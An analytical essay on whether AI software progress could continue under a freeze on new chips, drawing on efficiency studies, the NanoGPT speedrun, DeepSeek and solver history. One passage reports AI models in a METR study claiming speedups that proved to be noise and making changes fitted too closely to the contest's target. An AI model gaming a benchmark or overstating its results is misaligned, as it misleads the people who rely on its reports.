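Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar view, mostly by comparing published results. They estimate gains of 20× to 50× from the Transformer, 7× to 11× from mixture of experts, and 4.8× to 7× from sparse attention, and they class all three innovations as dependent on compute. Attention relates each token in a Transformer to the others, and the sparse version skips most of the pairs. The innovations they class as independent of compute, such as rotary embeddings and layer normalization, gave gains of about 1.7× each.

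They also trained small copies of OpenAI's GPT-2 at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured each method's compute-equivalent gain over a plain version:

| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
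| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention organises the attention calculation to suit a GPU's memory. It saved between a fifth and a third of the training time in these tests but didn't reduce the number of operations, so its gain by this measure is very small. Multi-query attention mainly reduces the resources needed to run a trained model.

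These results support the classification only weakly. The gains from the "independent" methods shrank as the model grew, and the combined gain fell by almost half. If that continued, the methods would help little in a large run. The "dependent" methods improved with size but never did better than the plain version on this measure. Their figures at the larger size are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the plain version after the same number of steps, which by the paper's definition should have given a gain of at least 1. The experiment cannot establish how any of these methods behaves at scale, because it used only two model sizes and stopped training long before the models had finished learning.

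There is better evidence that the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research group Forethought, cites two studies. One estimates a gain of 7× over a dense model at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both find that the gain keeps rising with compute, but they disagree about its size, since the larger estimate is for the smaller budget. Both estimates are well above the constant 2× that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier comparisons.

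Mixture of experts accounts for most of the 2.6× gain that the reconstruction counts as scale-independent. If mixture of experts is instead scale-dependent, and even if it contributed only 2×, the scale-dependent share rises from 88% to about 97%. Developers would then have gained very little from scale-independent changes to the architecture and training method since 2017.

It is less clear whether post-training depends on scale. Reinforcement learning can strengthen successes only if the model sometimes succeeds, so it may do little for a very small model. Forethought thinks it rather likely that the important post-training techniques work much better at larger scale, but knows of no experiment that measures this cleanly.

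### What a freeze would keep, and what it would end

In a freeze, a company would keep the gain f(C) it already has, but it would stop growing. If training runs kept getting larger, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by 63% a year, or more than fourfold in three years, without any new ideas.

Without new chips, the company loses the benefit of larger training runs. A forecast that holds training compute flat already includes that loss, so subtracting it again would count it twice. The forecast may also need a lower rate of software progress, because part of the historical 3× a year may have come from the growth in compute that has stopped.

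Forethought has estimated how large the correction might be, using the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, whose totals differ from the current ones. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold if training runs grew as they did historically, but only 155-fold if they stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This lowers the rate of progress from about 3.3× a year (doubling every 7 months) to about 1.9× a year (doubling every 13 months). Over a three-year freeze, software progress would multiply effective compute by about 35 at the faster rate and about 7 at the slower rate.

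The 13-month figure makes progress look steadier than it was. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the one-time change from LSTMs to Transformers. Without a change of that kind, progress at a fixed budget would have been far slower. The scale-independent innovations in the current version of the paper together give 2.6×, or about 17% a year if spread over 2017 to 2023. That rate is too low as a forecast of all software progress because it leaves out data and post-training, but it suggests that a freeze of three or four years could easily pass without a large gain from architecture.

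Scale dependence could also raise a forecast of efficiency gains. Forethought describes a world in which each level of compute makes a new set of methods worth using. Below that level, the methods are hard to notice because their advantage is small. In that world, the slow progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence of how much there is to find at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the newest set of methods could offer larger or smaller gains than earlier ones.

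If this picture is right, progress might hold up well early in a freeze, because researchers would have several years to study methods at the largest scale reached so far, which they have had the least time to explore. It might then slow as they used up the methods that work at that scale, since there would be no larger runs to make more methods available. We can't tell from past data how long that would take, because frontier training budgets have never stayed flat for several years.

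## Can better data, post-training and cheaper inference improve models on the same chips?

Experiments that give old and new methods the same budget can cleanly separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs, which the record of past models cannot do. Patel and Han published such an experiment in September 2026. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, they varied the training text as well as the model.

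### Old and new methods on one budget

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and similar choices) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far larger web scrapes and uses a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

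They trained combinations of recipe and text at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, trying several model sizes at each budget to find the best one. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't use loss because it depends on the text a model is predicting. They then calculated compute-equivalent gains from the OLMES scores.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 text gave a 12.0× gain over the 2019 text, or 1.51× a year, and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7× gain over the 2019 recipe, or 1.24× a year. Changing both together gave about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year. If the two separate gains multiplied, the total would be 44×. Patel and Han still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a text effect to a recipe effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores at one budget. The two findings are compatible, because effects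 that add in test scores multiply in compute only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The joint figure is the better guide for a forecast, because a developer would use new text and new recipes together.

At 1.57× a year, three years of software progress would multiply effective compute by 3.9. Before a freeze, the compute used in frontier training runs grows by about that factor every year.

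This comes close to measuring progress at a fixed training scale, because the old and new software had the same budget and growth in training runs could not inflate the result. But the people who developed the 2025 recipe and text had more compute for experiments every year, and someone had to train many trial models to learn which filters work. The experiment therefore measures how much improvement was available for small training runs, not how quickly researchers would have found it with a fixed stock of chips.

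The largest budget was also a million times smaller than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Patel and Han give reasons to think filtering helps large models less. A small model has little capacity, so bad text crowds out good text, while a large model may absorb both. Strict filtering also leaves less text. Frontier developers train on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so that they get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. With heavily filtered data, they would have to repeat the same text dozens of times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. Small runs probably underestimate the gain from better recipes, because many architecture changes exist to keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory, which tiny runs don't need. So for a frontier model, the 12.0× gain from data may be too high and the 3.7× gain from recipes too low.

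Which training data works best also depends on the test. The Pile, which combines 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect this is because OLMES mostly tests ordinary English prose. Different training text would have done better on a programming test.

In April 2026, Meta announced that its Muse Spark model could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta credited nine months of work on architecture, optimization and data curation. Nobody outside the company has separated those contributions, and the size of the gain depends partly on how good Maverick was. Still, if the claim is even roughly right, large gains in training efficiency continued beyond the methods in Patel and Han's sample.

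### Is most software progress data progress?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had argued before this experiment that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His best example is Qwen3. He considers its architecture and training setup practically identical to those of Llama 2, a much older and weaker model. He also expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on the kind of text used for GPT-3, no matter how much of it developers could find, would have done substantially worse on every benchmark. He says developers have replaced mostly uncurated web pages with material close to the tasks they care about, including synthetic mathematics and code, answers that doctors and scientists are paid to write, and replicas of websites and software in which models practise.

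Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience, without detailed measurements. Company spending fits his view. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending shows that the companies expect large gains, but not how large the gains are. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, is not fully persuaded, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

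Nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, provides a rough check. It costs about $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) splits this 600-fold fall into 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from engineering. The total comes from the costs of two real models, but the split is a guess by someone who disclaims expertise in training language models. Without the hardware gain, 100× remains, or about 1.9× a year, not far from Patel and Han's 1.57×.

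The same essay estimates that better learning algorithms have probably produced a total gain of less than 10× since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that this estimate is too low. It credits one newer optimizer, Muon, with a gain of about 2×. It also finds a gain of more than 10× on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, among model families that used neither distillation nor synthetic data. The HellaSwag result is stronger evidence against the importance of synthetic data than against Millidge's wider claim, since those families may also have had better-chosen text.

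If Millidge is right, a freeze would leave a large source of progress open. Writing expert answers and building practice environments takes people and money but relatively few chips, so companies unable to buy chips might spend more on this work. But models trained on such data tend to improve mainly on the tasks it covers. Millidge thinks the need to cover skills one by one suggests that reaching general ability this way would be slow and expensive. Filtering web text needs fewer people but has a natural limit. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, Common Crawl, and each better filter leaves less for the next one to improve.

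### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. The developer gives the teacher many prompts and records either its answers or the probability it assigns to each possible next token. The student learns more from an example with these probabilities than from ordinary text, because they show which words would have fitted at each point besides the one the writer chose.

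Epoch AI points out that most estimates of software progress count only the compute used to train the student model. If training the teacher model takes 100 units of compute and training the student takes 3, the first student requires 103 in total. The next student requires only 3 more, because the teacher already exists.

During a freeze, developers could still use distillation to train cheaper "student" models to imitate today's strongest models, their "teachers". This takes few chips and few people. But a student that only imitates its teacher will generally perform somewhat worse than the teacher does. Once students come close to the best existing teacher, developers can save more only by making the students smaller, and they need a better teacher to improve performance further.

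The results of training a student model on a teacher model's output also depend on how well the two match. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 40,000 mathematical solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as the teacher, got worse at many tasks outside mathematics but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Google's Gemma 3 got worse at every task they tested outside mathematics. They attribute the difference to how closely each student already resembled the teacher.

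Synthetic data is a wider category, and some of it can do more than copy. The simplest kind is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites good documents so that a developer can train on their content several times without repeating the same sentences. The reply about open models lists one training recipe in which rephrasing worked better than plain repetition. Rephrasing stretches a limited supply of good documents but adds no new knowledge.

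A more powerful method checks synthetic data before training on it. A model attempts a problem with a verifiable answer many times, and a program runs the code or compares the answer, keeping only the successes as training data. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, the next model can train on that one success and may then solve similar problems far more often. This does not require a stronger teacher, but the developer must run 50 attempts to get one useful example, using chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. The method also works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they consider it an open question whether it can replace fresh web text.

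### How much did reasoning training add?

Reinforcement learning uses the same cycle of attempts and checks to train models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent "reasoning model", trained in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measured the gain by fitting a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, then calculating how much pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On difficult science questions, it would have needed about 9× as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was around 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

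Judging by two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to this gain, with each multiplying it by roughly 3. The training is done only once, but the longer thinking uses extra compute every time the model answers. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and if the supply of new chips stopped, existing chips would have to generate them.

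These numbers are rough because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which models share a base. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and very small on a test of creative writing.

GPT-5 shows how a company could use better post-training to save pre-training compute. Its predecessor GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, finds that it performed at least as well as the trend in Meta's Llama 3 models would predict. But Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. For GPT-5, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less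 training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

Much of this gain was available because post-training had been so small. Until 2024, it typically used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. From that starting point, a tenfold increase in post-training adds 9% to the total compute for the run. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, and in September 2025 it thought they could not keep that up for much more than a year. On that forecast, the period when developers could scale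 up post-training with little extra total compute is now ending, so they would gain little from such scaling during a freeze that began in 2027.

The best models also began improving faster at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that they gained about 8 points a year on Epoch's capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. If a single change of method caused most of that acceleration, the faster pace may not last without another such change. But compute for experiments was also growing quickly in the same period, so we can't tell the cause from the timing alone.

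OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 full reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because it was short of time, compute for experiments and suitable training tasks. Competitors were pressing it to move quickly, and a larger model uses more compute on every practice attempt. A freeze would ease the time pressure, since no rival could pull ahead by buying new chips. Developers would still have large base models that had never been fully trained this way, and training them could bring real improvements at the frontier in the first year or two.

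### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Some recent experiments measure what further reinforcement learning buys. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems, and found that the share solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the share it approaches as compute grows. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They measured B at about 2 for their best recipe. With that value, tripling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 90% of the possible gain, and tripling compute again takes it only to 99%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000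 GPU-hours of their largest run correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000.

Adding compute soon brings very little if the recipe, model and problems stay the same, but better software can change the curve. Most of the adjustments tested made training more efficient without changing the ceiling much, though some raised it. In one test, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed training at first but gave a better final result. This is another gain that requires more inference compute.

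Model size mattered a great deal. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters found that larger ones learn more from each training example, and that reusing problems up to 25 times worked nearly as well as using fresh ones. So a shortage of problems may slow reinforcement learning less than the lack of a larger model.

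The ceiling exists partly because no model can solve more than 100% of a fixed set of problems. A developer can start a new curve by writing harder problems. Meta reports a different shape for Muse Spark, whose success on the training problems rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training steps. If that pattern held, each tenfold increase in compute would bring the same improvement, but a freeze would make tenfold increases very hard to achieve. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to their own runs and found that neither predicted later results reliably across all the tasks they tested.

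Researchers disagree about how much the ceiling depends on the base model. If reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses methods it already has, only a better base model can raise the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions by Qwen3-14B before and after training, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's attempts, although 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used it.

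They also gave the models 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, the base model usually solved more problems at least once, although the trained model did better on a single attempt. On a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. That change seems too large to dismiss, but overall the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more dependable. In a freeze, reinforcement learning would need chips to run the attempts and people to build tasks, and large further gains would probably require a larger model first.

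### Cheaper answers and the chips they free

Software can also reduce the compute needed to run a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying its token price by the number of tokens it used. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove those effects, the study looked only at models that anyone may download and run, where profit margins are thin, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3× a year, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.5× to 7× on science questions.

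This estimate is indirect because it measures prices rather than FLOP. It also includes the effect of distillation, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers the main explanation. As the largest models improve, small models distilled from them reach scores that once required a large model. If distillation is the main explanation, the 3× improvement would slow in a freeze once the small models caught up with the best large model available. Engineering gains, such as DeepSeek's changes to attention, do not need a better large model, but they are also limited, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

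Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the best models were larger and produced longer reasoning. At a fixed cost per test, scores on the science questions improved at about half the usual speed, and the slowdown was much smaller in mathematics and programming. The result is tentative, since it disappears in the small sample of seven record-setting models, but it suggests that part of recent progress came from using more chip time for each answer.

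Using less compute per answer can free chips for research, but the gain is limited. Suppose a company divides its compute equally between research and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and customers ask for no more than before. If the compute per answer falls by 3×, customers need only a sixth of the company's compute, and research compute rises by 67%. A second threefold fall adds 13% more, because there is little left to free. Research compute can at most double, and the gain is smaller for a company that, like Anthropic, already uses most of its compute for research.

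Customers would probably want more tokens, since demand has been growing fast. If they wanted three times as many, the saving would free no chips, though selling the extra tokens would bring in revenue.

More efficient inference would help researchers more directly where their work consists of running models. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data both depend on generating huge numbers of attempts, so a program that runs the same model three times faster yields three times as many attempts from the same chips. Replacing the model with a smaller one distilled from it does not help in the same way when the aim is to improve the large model itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws a related distinction between doing known tasks with less compute and becoming able to do new ones. In his model of AI research, sustained acceleration on fixed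 chips requires both, and faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

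## What has happened where hardware was fixed or scarce?

Volunteers have been improving AI software on fixed hardware since May 2024, in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. They compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model starts out as a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the clock stops when its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. Contributors may change the architecture, the optimizer and the low-level code, but not the training text. Each record builds on the code of the one before.

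### Two years of records

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records set by March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes (METR, 2026). In a July 2026 study, METR counted 82 records set by April, which made training 33 times faster.

One of the most important changes, in October 2024, was the Muon optimizer. When an optimizer updates a matrix of weights, a few directions of change usually dominate. Muon evens out their strength, so the model needs about a third less training text, while adding under 2% to the computing time for the same amount of text. The record fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Moonshot AI and Z.ai later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger.

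The next month, a contributor moved the code to FlexAttention, a new tool for skipping unneeded parts of the attention calculation, and cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, had done the difficult work when they built the tool.

Later gains were smaller. In July 2025, a contributor had the chip calculate only half of the product of a matrix and its own transpose, because that product is symmetric. Together with a change to how the code stores another matrix, this saved 1.6%. Around Christmas 2025, another contributor spent about three days trying roughly 30 ideas. Most failed, but a new attention design called paired-head attention saved 3.1%.

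The dates in the contest's repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, and METR's March figure give this history:

| Period | Record at start and end | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 45 to 2.93 minutes | 15.3× |
| 26 January to 24 May 2025 | No new record | None |
| 24 May to 24 October 2025 | 3.01 to 2.35 minutes | 1.29× |
| 24 October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 minutes | 1.64× |

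The third period starts from a slower time because the organisers had changed the timing rules and updated PyTorch.

Progress clearly slowed after January 2025 but later recovered. Contributors set six records between February and April 2025 on the contest's second track, which uses a 350-million-parameter model. Some of them had therefore switched tracks during the four-month gap, so the gap is weak evidence of a shortage of ideas. The later recovery owed much to one newcomer, who had spent six months studying language models in his free time. He came up with most of the changes described in his account, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. With so few people taking part, the pace of records depended heavily on who had time to work on them.

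### Did improvements get harder to find?

METR tried to measure the human effort behind each gain. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR then used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, and scaled those estimates up to match what the contributors had reported. Records since January 2025 took an estimated 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour.

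That cost stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR expresses this with a standard formula from the economics of research:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β were 1, doubling efficiency would halve the growth that the same effort brings. A constant cost for each 1% gain in efficiency, over a doubling, implies that β is about 0. METR finds this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

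I would trust the stability of this estimate more than its level. It leaves out around 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas, and METR's total for the whole contest is only about 1,650 hours. The AI model's guesses also agreed poorly with the contributors' own figures for individual records.

The labour cost of a 1% gain had already risen sharply once. Before January 2025 it was only about $200, because contributors were mostly copying or adapting known techniques. In METR's breakdown of the first 77 records, imported ideas made training 6.7× faster, adapted ideas 3.0× and newly invented ones 1.6×. An invented change took roughly eight times as much work per 1% gain as an imported one. In a worldwide freeze, frontier laboratories would have few outside ideas to import, so the slower period since early 2025, when training speed grew nearly 2× a year, is the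 better guide.

### How far the contest resembles a freeze

The number of chips is fixed, but experiments are extremely cheap. A full run uses eight chips for under two minutes, which costs about 50 cents if an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Testing an idea at full size costs a frontier laboratory far more. The contest shows that people can keep finding improvements on fixed hardware when experiment compute hardly limits them, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when compute does limit them.

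The ban on new training text pushes the other way, since a laboratory in a freeze could still improve its text.

Most of the contest's efficiency gain seems to have carried over to larger models, though some was lost, and the comparison is loose because the baselines and targets differ. In January 2025, the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, scaled the small model's code up to 350 million parameters. Training took 29.3 minutes, compared with 5.8 hours for the original code at that size, a 12× speedup. The small model's speedup was about 15× by then. An October 2024 version, scaled to 1.5 billion parameters, reached GPT-2's score on a common-sense test at 2.5× lower cost than a standard recipe, when the small model was already training at least 3.4× faster. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

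### What AI systems added

Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) lists the gains from three of them as 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The largest gain came from Aster itself, mostly by changing how the GPU fetches data from memory. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had not been applying one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR rates all four contributions as fairly shallow, though not noticeably shallower than most recent human ones.

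For its July study, METR gave six AI models the code of the 78th record, whose training run took 85.56 seconds, and a budget of up to $10,000 each to cover running the model and GPU time. It then re-ran the solutions that the models reported as faster. The apparent gains of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. Each of these two gains was equivalent to one or two typical human records.

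The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves speedups of about 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". Some changes, such as freezing part of the model when the loss was almost low enough, were too closely fitted to the contest's target to be useful elsewhere.

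METR summarises each model by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which it achieves no more than people would for the same money. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend a lot on the assumed price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for a 1% gain, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

How the cost breaks down matters more for a freeze. GPU time for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave each model constant access to 32 H100s, while the human contributors mostly worked on a single GPU. AI systems that work this way save labour by using more chips.

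These models are no longer the strongest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains models, has tested them on a different track of the contest. On that track, only the optimizer and related settings may change, and the score is the number of training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks, using roughly 14,000 hours of H200 time (the H200 is an H100 with more memory). Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. But both models built on methods people had published during the contest. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither model improved on the baseline.

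Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a later round of 153 runs by 18 models, each run using eight H200s for up to about eight days. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. That closed 81.7% of what appears to be the gap between the starting recipe and the best human record, so people were probably still ahead. But the improvement since May is large, and METR's 1.5% does not establish a limit on what AI systems can add.

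### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Chinese developers have had to work with fewer and often worse chips than their American rivals, though their supply never stopped. The United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese buyers, with about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links between chips. The US government restricted the H800 too in October 2023.

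DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares the final training run, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours, with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 did at least as well on most tests with about an eleventh of the GPU-hours.

Nearly all of that saving came from V3's sparse mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama, or 11.5 times as much.

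DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The chips can process these up to twice as fast, and in DeepSeek's smaller tests the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. The overall speedup was less than twofold because moving data between chips also takes time. V3's training ran at nearly the same FLOP per GPU-hour as Llama's, which used 16-bit numbers. The low-precision arithmetic and careful scheduling of data transfers therefore seem to have offset the slower links and the overhead of sparse experts, with little net gain in speed.

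Compressed attention memory mainly helps after training. As a Transformer generates text, it stores numbers for every earlier token and reuses them to produce each new one. With long texts, these numbers take up much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's design stores a compressed version for each token and reconstructs the numbers when they are needed. DeepSeek introduced the design with V2 in May 2024 and reported that V2 needed 93.3% less of this memory than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model. Maximum generation speed rose 5.76-fold and training cost fell by 42.5%, though sparse experts contributed to both.

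In September 2025, DeepSeek added sparse attention in an experimental version called V3.2. A small part of the model, which uses little compute, scores the earlier tokens, and the full attention calculation uses only the 2,048 that score highest. DeepSeek cut the price of using the model by more than half, but the price cut is only a rough guide to the compute saved.

### Why DeepSeek is a weak test

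The comparison with Llama overstates how inventive DeepSeek was, because Meta had deliberately chosen a simple dense design. Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, and Meta adopted the approach for Llama 4 in 2025, although no chip shortage forced it to. The GPU-hours also cover only V3's final run. DeepSeek's technical report leaves out the cost of earlier research and test runs, the work that a freeze on new chips would restrict most.

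Chinese companies also kept gaining chips and compute, though more slowly than they wanted. DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the export controls began. After the controls began, Chinese companies could buy weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with them, rent capacity abroad, and get a growing number of chips from Huawei.

Chinese laboratories could also learn from laboratories with more compute, through published research and possibly by training on the answers of those laboratories' models. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models in this way. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much the answers improved the Chinese models. If they helped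 a lot, part of the progress China made with scarce chips depended on America's larger supply.

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the American ones. In Prime Intellect's later test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got down to 2,930 steps, just behind Opus 5 at 2,920 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 3,042, though far behind Fable 5. This is one narrow test of research skill, and borrowed methods or a growing chip supply could explain the result just as well as efficiency gains made in China.

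Josephson sees DeepSeek's V3 as a sign that algorithms can bring real advances despite limited hardware, but adds that V3's most important innovations work best at scale. This is a bigger problem for a newcomer with few chips than for a large laboratory, which in a freeze would keep the gains it already gets from scale. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

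### New software on old computers

Older fields of computing have much longer records, and in some of them researchers have run old and new software on the same machines. One is SAT solving, the search for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, which engineers use to check chip designs. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared modern solvers on computers from around 1999 with solvers about 20 years old on modern computers. They concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. In chess, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated that a modern version of Stockfish could play at the level of the 1997 world champion on an ordinary PC from 1994.

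The best numbers come from mathematical optimisation. A linear program is a problem of finding the best plan under constraints such as limited stock, and a mixed-integer program also requires some quantities to be whole numbers. Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that better algorithms had made solvers about 9× faster on linear programs and about 50× faster on mixed-integer ones, while hardware had become about 20× faster. The algorithmic gains average 12% and 22% a year over 20 years. These averages understate the improvement because the old software could not solve many of the problems in a reasonable time.

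Linear programming had improved much faster before that. Robert Bixby, who co-founded two of the leading solver companies, estimated that algorithms became 3,300× faster between 1988 and 2004, or about 66% a year. He used different problems and let the new software choose the best of several algorithms, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. But the difference is large, and computers kept getting faster throughout, so software progress can evidently slow without a hardware freeze. If AI research slowed during a chip freeze, the lack of chips would not necessarily be the reason.

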